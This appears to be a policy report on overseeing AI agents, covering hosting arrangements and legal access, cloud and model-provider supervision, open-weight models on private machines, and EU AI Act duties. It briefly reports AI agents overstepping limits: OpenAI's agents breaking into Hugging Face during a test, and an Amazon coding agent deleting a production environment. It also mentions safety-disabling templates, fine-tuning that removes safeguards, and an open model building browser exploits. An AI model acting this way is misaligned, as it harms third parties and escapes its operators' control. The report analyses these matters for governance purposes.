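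| Arrangement | What the provider or developer has | What the hospital has | Who must answer the prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything hosted | The session history and files in the sandbox | The original patient file | The provider |
| Own sandbox, hosted harness and model | The session history, including the parts of the file that the agent read | The file, and any logs from the sandbox | The provider, for the session history |
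| Own harness and sandbox, hosted model | Prompts and answers, for as long as its terms allow | The file and the full session history | The provider, for whatever it still has; the hospital for the rest, if France accepts a treaty request |
| Open weights, everything local | Nothing | Everything | The hospital, if France accepts a treaty request |
| Closed weights on the hospital's machines | Licence and billing records, and any usage reports the software sends | Everything else | The developer, for its own records; the hospital for the rest, if France accepts a treaty request |

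When everything is hosted, the prosecutors can serve a warrant on the provider in the United States and may not need to contact the hospital. The provider can object or try to redirect them to its customer, as Microsoft and AWS say they do. But an American court can forbid the provider to tell the hospital, which might never learn that prosecutors had read the patient's records. Bringing the sandbox in-house protects the pages the agent never opened, but the test results it read are still in the provider's session history.

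Moving the harness into the hospital makes a larger difference, because the full history is then in the hospital's own database. The provider may have 30 days of prompts, or none under a zero-retention agreement, though it can keep flagged sessions for longer. The prosecutors would have to act quickly or send France a treaty request, which takes longer but lets a French authority examine the request first.

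In the all-local arrangement, the prosecutors have no American company to serve with an order if the hospital owns its servers. If the hospital rents them from an American cloud company, even in Paris, that company holds the disks and could be ordered to hand over their contents. The hospital would then want to encrypt the disks with keys that only it holds, or rent from a certified provider such as S3NS instead.

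Closed weights on the hospital's machines give nearly the same protection, but if the support contract lets the developer's engineers log in remotely to fix faults, an American court might find that the developer controls the logs they can reach. The hospital could require the engineers to work on site, or it could approve each remote session and hide patient data during it.

Under all five arrangements, French authorities can pursue the hospital directly. A judge can order it to produce the agent's logs or send police to search the server room, although French law gives medical records extra protection. Any operator that runs its own machines likewise answers to the courts of the country where it is. Self-hosting may even give investigators more to find, since a hospital's complete session history includes a detailed account of every letter the agent drafted. The hospital has to decide how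 long to keep that history, some of which it may need for patient care or for its duties under the EU's AI Act.

The hospital does benefit from receiving the demand itself. It knows about the demand, can ask its lawyers to contest it, and can check that it hands over only the records the order covers. A provider with thousands of customers may handle demands more expertly, but it has less at stake in one patient's privacy.

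If the hospital runs the harness in Lyon but rents the model from an American company, a patient's test results leave the hospital with every call that includes them. If the company processes them in the United States, each of those calls needs a legal basis under the GDPR's transfer rules. If it uses a data centre in Frankfurt, the data may never leave the EU, but the company still has it for as long as its terms allow.

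The hospital could remove names and dates of birth before each call, but a rare diagnosis and a date of admission may be enough to identify someone. It might do better to use a local open-weight model for anything involving a patient's file and a stronger hosted model for tasks such as comparing suppliers' prices. The harness would have to enforce that division, because a doctor could otherwise send a test result abroad by pasting it into the wrong window.

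## Oversight through model providers and cloud companies

A government that can order a host to hand over records can also require it to keep certain records, find out who its customers are, and refuse to serve some of them. Governments already require banks to check their customers' identities and question suspicious payments, and require airlines to keep passenger records and refuse to board some people. A regulator can supervise a few large hosts more easily than the thousands of operators who rent from them.

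*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving this oversight role to "compute providers", the companies that supply large amounts of computing power. It focuses mainly on the most capable models, which developers train on thousands of specialised chips. Its definition of a compute provider includes a technology company that supplies computing power to its own AI researchers, so a developer could not escape the rules by owning its data centre.

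### Four roles for a cloud company

| Role | What the cloud company would do | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect buildings, firmware and networks, so that nobody steals weights or disrupts a widely used model | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record-keeping | Keep information about customers and how much computing they use | Already routine, partly for billing |
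| Verifying | Check who customers are and whether their work matches what they reported | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of computing; impossible for details of code or data without looking at them |
| Enforcing | Slow, limit or end a customer's service | Easy for a whole account; impossible for a particular model without looking at code or data |

Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a developer claims to have trained several small models instead of one large one. The developer's cloud company can compare that claim with how its machines were used and tell the regulator if the two don't match. The developer might then split the work among several cloud companies, so Heim and colleagues want all of them to report in the same format.

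This works less well for agents. A cloud company can recognize a large training run from the type of work and the amount of computing, but these reveal almost nothing about what an agent is doing. The same open-weight model on the same rented GPUs could repair a retailer's builds or look for weaknesses in a hospital's network. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, but they also judge that it could not identify that system without looking at the customer's code or data. The company could still close the whole account after a victim complained.

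### What each host can see

The provider of a hosted model is in a better position to notice such an attack, because the model cannot work without readable text.

| | Model provider | Cloud company renting out a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account, payment details and the keys used for each call | Account and payment details, and sometimes who owns the business |
| Text | Prompts, answers and the tool results that the harness sends | Normally none, unless it looks inside the customer's machine |
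| Hardware and power | Only for the machines that run the model | Which chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much power they draw |
| Network traffic | Calls to the model | The addresses the machine contacts and how much data it sends |

Suppose a fraudster runs a harness on a rented server and calls a hosted model. The model provider receives a request for 500 messages that pretend to come from a bank, while the cloud company sees a small server that sends a lot of email. Either company might become suspicious, and their combined evidence would be strong, but they may never share what they see. A careful fraudster would also split the work among several accounts or describe it as staff training.

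Providers keep some of this text so that they can investigate later. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the main providers' documentation as of May 2026. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, although approved customers could have their content excluded. Google's cloud kept such logs for 90 days under its standard terms. Anthropic's usage policy set out penalties that escalated from slowing an account to suspending it and then closing it. These documents show that a provider can act against misuse, but not how often it does so or how much misuse it misses.

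When an operator buys a model through a cloud company, both that company and the model's developer may supervise its use. Google, for example, checks images that its cloud customers send to Claude for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. Ansari points out that the operator can't configure Google's check or appeal against it. However, the check makes misuse harder to hide because Anthropic can't switch it off.

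### Rules on identifying customers

Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another under a false name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. BIS noted that other industries already had similar "know your customer" rules.

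According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), the proposal would also require a cloud company to tell the Commerce Department if it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge would not be an excuse.

The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from the last days of the first Trump administration and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. It was still unfinished in March 2025, according to the entry for the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* in AGORA, a policy database. The rule would have exempted American customers, but Heim and colleagues wanted to include those who use enough computing to train a leading model.

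The Commerce Department's November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips introduced a narrower duty to check customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not treated renting out computing power as an export, so Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

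The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that operate as a single system.

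The rule applies wherever the chips are, including data centres in countries that may have no identification rules of their own. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and may still change the details.

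This will help to enforce export policy, but it will do little to catch people who misuse agents. A fraudster needs far fewer than 760 chips, and the rule applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, regardless of what their agents do. It would not cover an American criminal with a plausible company name.

### Twenty tools for supervising models in use

Most AI rules based on computing power apply to model training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Ansari argues that such rules miss much of what makes an agent capable, such as its tools and the time the model spends reasoning. Ansari therefore identified twenty ways to supervise models in use.

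Six of the 20 measures monitor use, for example by counting the tokens in each request or recording which account sent it. Seven verify what happened, for example by signing the model's tool calls so that the provider can detect tampering. The other seven enforce limits, for example by filtering a model's answers, capping how fast an account can send requests, or suspending the account.

Ansari rated each tool from 1 to 4. A tool gets a 1 if a major provider already has the necessary commercial technology in production, and a 2 if the technology exists but needs two or three more years of work. A 3 means important parts are missing, and a 4 means the tool is only an academic idea. Ansari relied mostly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and surveyed Amazon's less thoroughly.

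Fifteen of the twenty tools got a 1, but a tool can get that score without being complete enough for a regulator to rely on. For example, the reporting of safety test results got a 1. Companies publish these results, but Ansari found no company that offered independent or cryptographic proof that it ran the tests as described.

A second person independently rated seven of the tools, chosen at random, and agreed with the first rater on five. On the other two, signed tool calls and the inspection of a model's reasoning, the second rater's score was one point more cautious. Ansari reports a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, and the stricter version gives 0.53. Seven tools are too few for either number to mean much. Ansari's final table keeps the more favourable score for both disputed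 tools, even though the stated method is to settle doubts cautiously. With the second rater's scores, the count would be thirteen.

The ratings also assume that the operator cooperates. Ansari tested this assumption by asking how each tool would fare against different opponents.

| Opponent | Tools rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with moderate resources | 6 |
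| A user with the resources of a state | 3 |
| An operator with the resources of a state | 0 |

A state can run a model on its own machines, where no provider counts its tokens or filters its answers. Ansari rates seventeen tools as inadequate against such an operator and three (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) as partly useful. Ansari argues that rate limits would help because the state would still need a commercial platform to work at scale, but this argument is weak because a state with its own data centres might not need one.

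The ratings do not cover locally run models, even when the person running them has only ordinary resources. The fifteen tools are therefore mostly ways to supervise customers who have chosen to stay with a host.

### Who should have the last word

For customers who stay, the host's power to intervene raises the question of whether the host should also decide what their agents may do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two answers. One gives special authority to the provider, which knows the model best and is often the first to discover that it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other leaves the final decision on each important action to the operator, which knows the circumstances and is accountable for the result.

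Wang favours leaving most business decisions to the operator. Suppose an agent is about to send a confidential file to a law firm. The provider sees the file and the address, but does not know whether the client has approved the firm, whether the address is a lawyer's personal account, or who in the company may authorise the transfer. Similarly, a command that changes a server's settings may be routine on a test machine but cost a day's sales on the machine that takes payments.

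Wang, who works for the Toronto company Ond Holdings, recommends Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a scheme from Wang's earlier work. It would record who approved an action, under which policy, and what the agent then did, in a form that survives a change of provider. Wang admits that closeness to the scheme may bias the comparison.

Wang does seem to interpret some of the evidence in operators' favour. Wang reads official frameworks from five jurisdictions and finds that responsibility is moving towards operators. But the American, Singaporean, Japanese and Canadian documents are largely voluntary guidance, much of it written for organisations that use AI, so their focus on operators is unsurprising. The EU's law is binding, and it places more of the responsibility on providers than the other frameworks do. Wang also presents Dario Amodei's call for tests that could block a model's release as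 a claim to authority for providers, although such tests would also restrict providers.

The strongest objection to Wang's position is that a business may not be able to detect a dangerous ability in the model it uses. Wang accepts this and proposes dividing the decisions. The provider would decide whether to release a model and whether to give it access to dangerous tools, and the operator would decide whether a particular action goes ahead. Another objection is that some operators are careless. Wang answers that providers can set minimum safeguards for everyone, but each bank or hospital must still apply its own rules.

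This division makes sense when the operator bears the consequences, as when a retailer's agent wipes the retailer's own database. But when a fraudster's agent empties a pensioner's account, the pensioner bears the loss, and the fraudster's knowledge of the context is no reason to defer to the fraudster. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm also fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in the test. The argument from consequences therefore supports outside intervention whenever an agent threatens people other than its operator.

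Wang proposes "layered dual control" for cases that involve both a dangerous ability and a business's own circumstances. This probably means that either side can refuse, which is safe when inaction is harmless. But a hospital whose agent manages urgent transfers may do harm by waiting, and in the Pentagon dispute each side considered the other's veto unacceptable. A contract or law would have to specify in advance who prevails and how quickly the loser can appeal.

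### Privacy and concentrated power

Heim and colleagues have a fairly good answer to the worry that cloud companies would spy on their customers. Their scheme relies on billing records and basic data about hardware use, most of which the companies already have. It covers only customers who use enormous amounts of computing, nearly all of which are businesses. Laws such as the GDPR protect people's data more strictly than companies' data. In many cases the cloud company would keep the records itself and give them to the government only when existing law required it, for example under a warrant.

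That answer does not apply to model providers, because their records contain what people wrote, and an agent may add a patient's test results or a family's bank statements. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications and notes that the law on it is unsettled. Automatic filters intrude less than staff who read conversations. Storing records for less time also protects users, but it means missing the slow attacks that are the reason for Anthropic's 30-day rule.

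The other worry is that a few companies would gain power over everyone else. Wang cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, and an index of developers' transparency that fell from 58 to 40 the same year. It is uncomfortable to have companies supervise others while becoming less open about themselves. To address this, Wang would leave decisions about particular actions, and the records of them, with the operator, which also makes it easier to change providers.

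Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would apply only to customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But providers supervise customers of every size, so this threshold would not help a small retailer if a provider's filter closed its account by mistake. Heim and colleagues suggest milder steps that would limit the damage, such as asking for an explanation first, as a bank does with an unusual payment, or slowing the account during an investigation. The retailer should also be able to appeal to somebody outside the company that closed its account.

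A cloud company may also be reluctant to act against a customer it depends on. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. If one of these developers hid a training run, its cloud company would have to report a partner whose success it shares. Because the cloud company might not do so, a regulator would need the power to inspect its records without warning.

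## Open-weight agents on private machines: what oversight remains

If an agent runs entirely on its operator's own hardware, with open weights and a local harness and sandbox, no cloud company has records of it or can suspend its server, and no model provider reads its prompts. How worrying this is depends on what the agent can do, which depends partly on how large a model the operator's machine can hold.

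### What fits on a private machine

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, which usually means the memory on the GPU. A short formula gives the amount:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users can compress them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with 14 billion parameters needs 7 GB and one with a trillion needs 500 GB.

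| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | A gaming computer or a good laptop |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 15.5 GB | One high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU |
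| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 550 GB | A server with eight 80 GB GPUs, with little room to spare |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | A server with eight 288 GB GPUs, or several older servers |

The model also needs working memory, and agents use a lot of it because their session histories are long. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model, stores about 131,000 bytes for each token of history. A history of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 13 GB, more than three times the 4 GB its compressed weights occupy. Newer designs store less per token, but a long task can still use up the memory of a machine that loaded the model easily.

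Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token. This makes the model faster but doesn't shrink its file, because different tokens use different parameters. It is therefore practically impossible to run the model on a single consumer graphics card, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

A server that can hold Kimi costs several hundred thousand dollars. Companies, universities and governments can buy one, but most others who want their own copy will rent a server from a cloud company, which can shut it down.

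### How far behind the best closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

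Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but the lag grows each day until somebody releases a better open model. The average lag is a steadier measure, and the research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that it had been four months for the best open-weight models since January.

The lag is longer for some abilities. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute had put that gap at four to seven months in the summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

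The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so the smaller figure probably understates the gap. Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores models on how real agent sessions go, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

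A home user is further behind than most of these figures suggest, because the leading open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the best models. If that is still true, somebody with a gaming card can now run a model roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling in late 2025.

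The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some months to prepare after a closed model gains a dangerous ability, before anyone can download a model that has it. But some dangerous abilities have already reached open-weight models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

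### A survey of exposed servers

Nobody knows how many agents run on private machines. The closest thing to a count is *Silent Brothers*, a survey of Ollama that SentinelLABS and Censys published in January 2026. Ollama is a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models. It normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. The survey looked for copies whose owners had done this.

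Over 293 days the scans found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News. Most were there only briefly: 36% appeared in the scans just once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. The models were mostly small enough to run on ordinary computers. The 8-to-14-billion-parameter range was the most common, and 72% of the compressed formats recorded used 4 bits.

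SentinelLABS reports that 48% of the servers advertised tool use. That label applies only to the model, and the scan could not detect whether a harness was connected to carry out the model's requests. SentinelLABS therefore overstates its finding when it describes these servers as able to run code and reach other systems. They could supply the model for an agent, but the share that did so may be much smaller than 48%.

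The researchers also found at least 201 servers with a standard template meant to turn off a model's safety limits. That is about one in 900, though they could see only some of the templates in use.

The location figures depend on how the researchers grouped the networks. When grouped by type of network, 56% of the servers were on fixed telecom lines, which include home broadband. When grouped by kind of infrastructure, 32% were on large cloud companies' machines and another 32% were on telecom and home networks. Large cloud companies could therefore suspend the machines running nearly a third of the servers.

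Between 16% and 19% of the servers, depending on the method, had no classification. SentinelLABS calls this part of the infrastructure anonymous, but a missing label in a scanner's database doesn't mean the owner can't be identified. The internet company that assigned the address may know who its customer is, and police can ask for the name. A security team that wants to warn the owner has more difficulty, because it has no legal power to get the name.

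The survey covered only servers that their owners had left open. A correctly configured copy of Ollama is invisible from outside, so the survey does not measure how many people run models privately, and the people it missed are probably more careful. An open server also does not imply that its owner is misusing it. The Hacker News describes a criminal service, uncovered by the company Pillar Security, that found exposed model servers and resold access to them at a discount. The servers' owners were victims of this scheme and paid for the electricity it used.

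### What EU law asks of a private operator

The EU's AI Act applies to some operators who have no provider above them and to developers outside Europe. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are, so Moonshot's location in Beijing does not exempt it.

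The Act calls an operator a "deployer". A person who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist whose agent sorts family photographs, has no deployer duties.

The Act places few duties on businesses unless they use AI for something it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The retailer's agent for repairing builds falls outside this class. If the retailer also used an agent to rank applicants, Article 26 would require it to assign oversight of that agent to competent, trained people with real authority. The retailer would have to monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it posed a serious risk. The retailer would also have to keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control".

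Under Article 26 of the Act, an operator's duty to keep logs depends on which logs it controls. When everything is hosted, the provider has most of the logs and the operator has to keep only those it receives. An operator that runs everything locally has to keep all the logs, but no provider has another copy, and Article 26 doesn't require the operator to send copies to anyone else. An inspector would then rely on a record that the operator could have altered.

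The Act has two exemptions for open-source AI, but neither would help the retailer with its job applicants. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans, or have to disclose that they are AI. Article 53 spares the developer of an openly licensed model from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

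To qualify for the Article 53 exemption, a model needs both open weights and a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute it. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence, so the model's exemption depends on that licence's terms. The Act requires less than many open-source advocates do. Its exemption doesn't require the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition does, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no such account in any of the sixteen notable open releases it examined.

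The Article 53 exemption also ends when a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training calculations. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, took about 5.8 × 10^24. Training compute grows with the number of parameters used per token, which rose from 32 billion in K2.5 to about 104 billion in K3.1 Pro. On the same amount of text, K3.1 Pro would have taken about 1.9 × 10^25. The best open-weight model is therefore probably above the threshold, and its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, though it may struggle to learn of incidents on machines it can't monitor.

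### When an operator becomes a provider

Under the Act, "provider" includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it to use under their own name, even if only for themselves. A retailer that assembled an applicant-ranking agent from open weights and its own harness would probably be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The retailer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the agent meets the Act's requirements.

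An operator also becomes the provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general office agent to rank applicants would be enough, even without any change to the weights.

Changing the model itself rarely has this effect. The European Commission suggested in its July 2025 guidelines that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10^24 calculations, which would take a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips about 19 years at a realistic 40% of its top speed.

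Almost no private operator will cross that threshold, which spares small companies from paperwork meant for large developers. But the test measures effort, and brief extra training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes the protections inside a model. Someone who removes them this way from a private copy usually takes on no new duties as a model provider, although the rules on high-risk uses still apply.

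Most duties for high-risk uses are not yet in force because the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates for high-risk systems, and ComplexDiscovery confirms that the regulation did not change the general date of 2 August 2026 or the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office.

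| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and the AI Office's powers over model developers |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, including operators' duties on oversight and logs |
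| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys |

The retailer would therefore have until December 2027 to organise its oversight and logs. Even then, the authorities would seldom know about a private agent unless the retailer told them, an applicant complained or an employee reported it. The law will mainly affect businesses that intend to obey it, but it still matters because many of agents' mistakes will happen in those businesses.

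### Where outsiders can still act

An open-weight agent on a private machine still depends on other people at some points. Someone has to publish its weights and sell the hardware, and the agent has to use other people's systems to do anything outside that machine.

| Point of contact | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Every future copy of the model | Models already public, and those of other developers |
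| Model repository | People who download from the main sites | Existing copies and other sources |
| Hardware sale | Buyers of large servers | Gaming cards, and anything already sold |
| Websites and online services | Any agent that acts on their systems | Work that stays on the private machine |
| Payment services | Agents that spend or receive money through them | Agents that do neither |
| Agent identification | Operators who want others to recognise their agents | Operators who don't |
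| Liability | Operators whom a victim can find and who can pay | The anonymous and the insolvent |
| Public traces | Agents whose actions leave evidence in public | Agents that work quietly |

### Before the download

The decision to publish weights has the widest effect, and no one can reverse it. In the Ollama survey, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families by every measure, so the choices of three developers shaped what ran on a very large number of the machines.

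In October 2026, Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. Leaving material out of training is a sensible precaution because anyone who wants the ability back has to teach it to the model.

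Cutting data from the later training can't have removed everything the model knew about hacking, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. The cut limited what the later training added, but anyone with a copy of K3 still had access to whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

Moonshot also sold access to the new model for about twelve days before it published the weights. Such a delay helps safety because the developer can watch how people use the model and let outsiders test it while it can still withhold the weights. A few months would be more useful than twelve days, at some commercial cost. A government could require such a delay, but only of developers within its reach. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

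Most people get open-weight models from a few repositories, above all Hugging Face, which can remove a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or attach a warning. Removing a model makes it harder to find but doesn't affect copies people already have. Safety notices may be more valuable. If someone discovers a flaw in a popular model, a repository can post a notice where users look for updates, much as software companies announce security fixes.

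A repository can also check the code that comes with a model. The page for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model, carries a "custom code" label, and its sample instructions for one common library have the user trust code supplied with the model. An operator who followed the advice to refuse such code would have to find another way to run the model.

Hardware controls work better for large models than for small ones. A seller of eight-GPU servers usually knows who the customer is and can refuse a suspicious one. But a server with eight H100 chips, enough to hold Amazon Ergo at 4 bits, has only about 1% of the computing power at which the American rule on remote access begins to apply. Small models can run on gaming cards, which shops have sold to consumers by the million. Registering every buyer would be a large intrusion for little benefit, because most buyers want to play games.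 Location checks on chips would not help either, because they provide no information about the model.

### When the agent goes online

An agent that only reads and writes files on its owner's machine rarely harms anyone else directly. Fraud, break-ins and harassment generally involve somebody else's website, mailbox or bank account, and the operators of those systems can defend them without knowing where the model runs. A website can limit how fast an account acts, require a fresh login before a risky step, or hold a large order until a person confirms it. Ansari observes that controls outside the model can persist after someone modifies the model. They therefore suit open-weight models better than refusals built in by the developer.

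The protection is uneven. A bank can afford to examine each transfer, but a small charity with an online donation form may not notice an agent. Some harmful work also needs no contact with outsiders until the end. A model can write a thousand fraudulent letters on a private machine, and no outsider sees any sign of them until a company carries the letters or a recipient opens one.

Payment services have an advantage over most websites because they already have to verify their customers. If an agent buys something with a card, the payment leads back to a named account, regardless of who made the model. Banks can let a customer give an agent a separate card with a low limit, which also protects the customer from the agent's mistakes. Stolen cards weaken the link to a real person, as they do in human fraud, and cryptocurrency payments may not involve a bank.

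Agent identification would let a website's operator know that a visitor is an agent and who is responsible for it. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, the agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public register. The shop can then see which agents have someone responsible for them, but an agent without a signature may look like an ordinary visitor. Identification therefore works best as a condition for valuable actions. For example, a shop might let anyone browse but accept large automated orders only from agents with a signature.

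### After the harm

Anyone harmed by an agent can sue its operator under ordinary negligence law, and fraud remains a crime whatever tool the fraudster used. Running everything locally simplifies responsibility in one respect, because the operator has no model provider or cloud company to blame. The victim still has to find the operator and prove carelessness, and the operator has the logs. A court can order the operator to disclose them, but only after someone has identified the right defendant.

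In 2025 the EU withdrew a proposal for special rules on AI liability, but its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether that exclusion covers free weights from a company that also sells access to the same model.

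Insurance could extend the reach of liability. An insurer that covers a self-hosting business can ask who oversees the agent, where the logs go and how quickly the business installs updates, and can charge more for poor answers. That puts pressure on careless businesses but not on criminals, who don't buy liability insurance.

When nobody else has checked an agent, oversight depends on public traces of its activity. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and listed twelve kinds of trace that outsiders could use to detect an AI system operating outside human control. These include conversations that users post, activity in public code repositories, leaked keys and reports to incident databases. The researchers had no confirmed case to test the list against.

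Bollinger and colleagues consider network traffic to the companies that run large models the most reliable trace of an agent. They argue that a highly capable agent has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud companies. This was a reasonable assumption for the best models when they wrote in June 2026. It fails for an agent that runs on a private server with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about three months behind the best, because the agent sends no such traffic. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

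Other traces do not depend on where the model runs. A user may post a worrying conversation, and a company whose agent deletes its production systems may have to explain the outage to its customers. Bollinger and colleagues describe a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after a coding agent at Amazon's cloud company tried to fix a bug by deleting and rebuilding the environment. Such evidence arrives late and covers only what somebody chose or had to disclose, but incident reports can still warn other operators who use the same model.

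### The case for running agents privately

Running an agent privately also has benefits that hosted services can't fully match, most obviously confidentiality. An agent with local weights can read a patient's whole file, a lawyer's notes or a journalist's sources without sending any of it to another company. Most people who want this have ordinary reasons, so a rule that treated private agents as suspicious would mainly burden them.

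Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, gives examples of people who could not have rented what they needed. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Mozilla has an interest in the argument, but GLM-5.3 attacked its browser in Epoch AI's test, so it also has reason to know the risks.

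Researchers need open weights too. With the weights, they can examine a model's internal calculations, repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and publish results that its developer dislikes. With a hosted model, they depend on the provider to leave it unchanged, which Anthropic did not do when it covertly weakened Fable 5 for some AI research. Much of what the public knows about the weaknesses of Chinese models comes from a government institute that downloaded the weights and ran its own tests.

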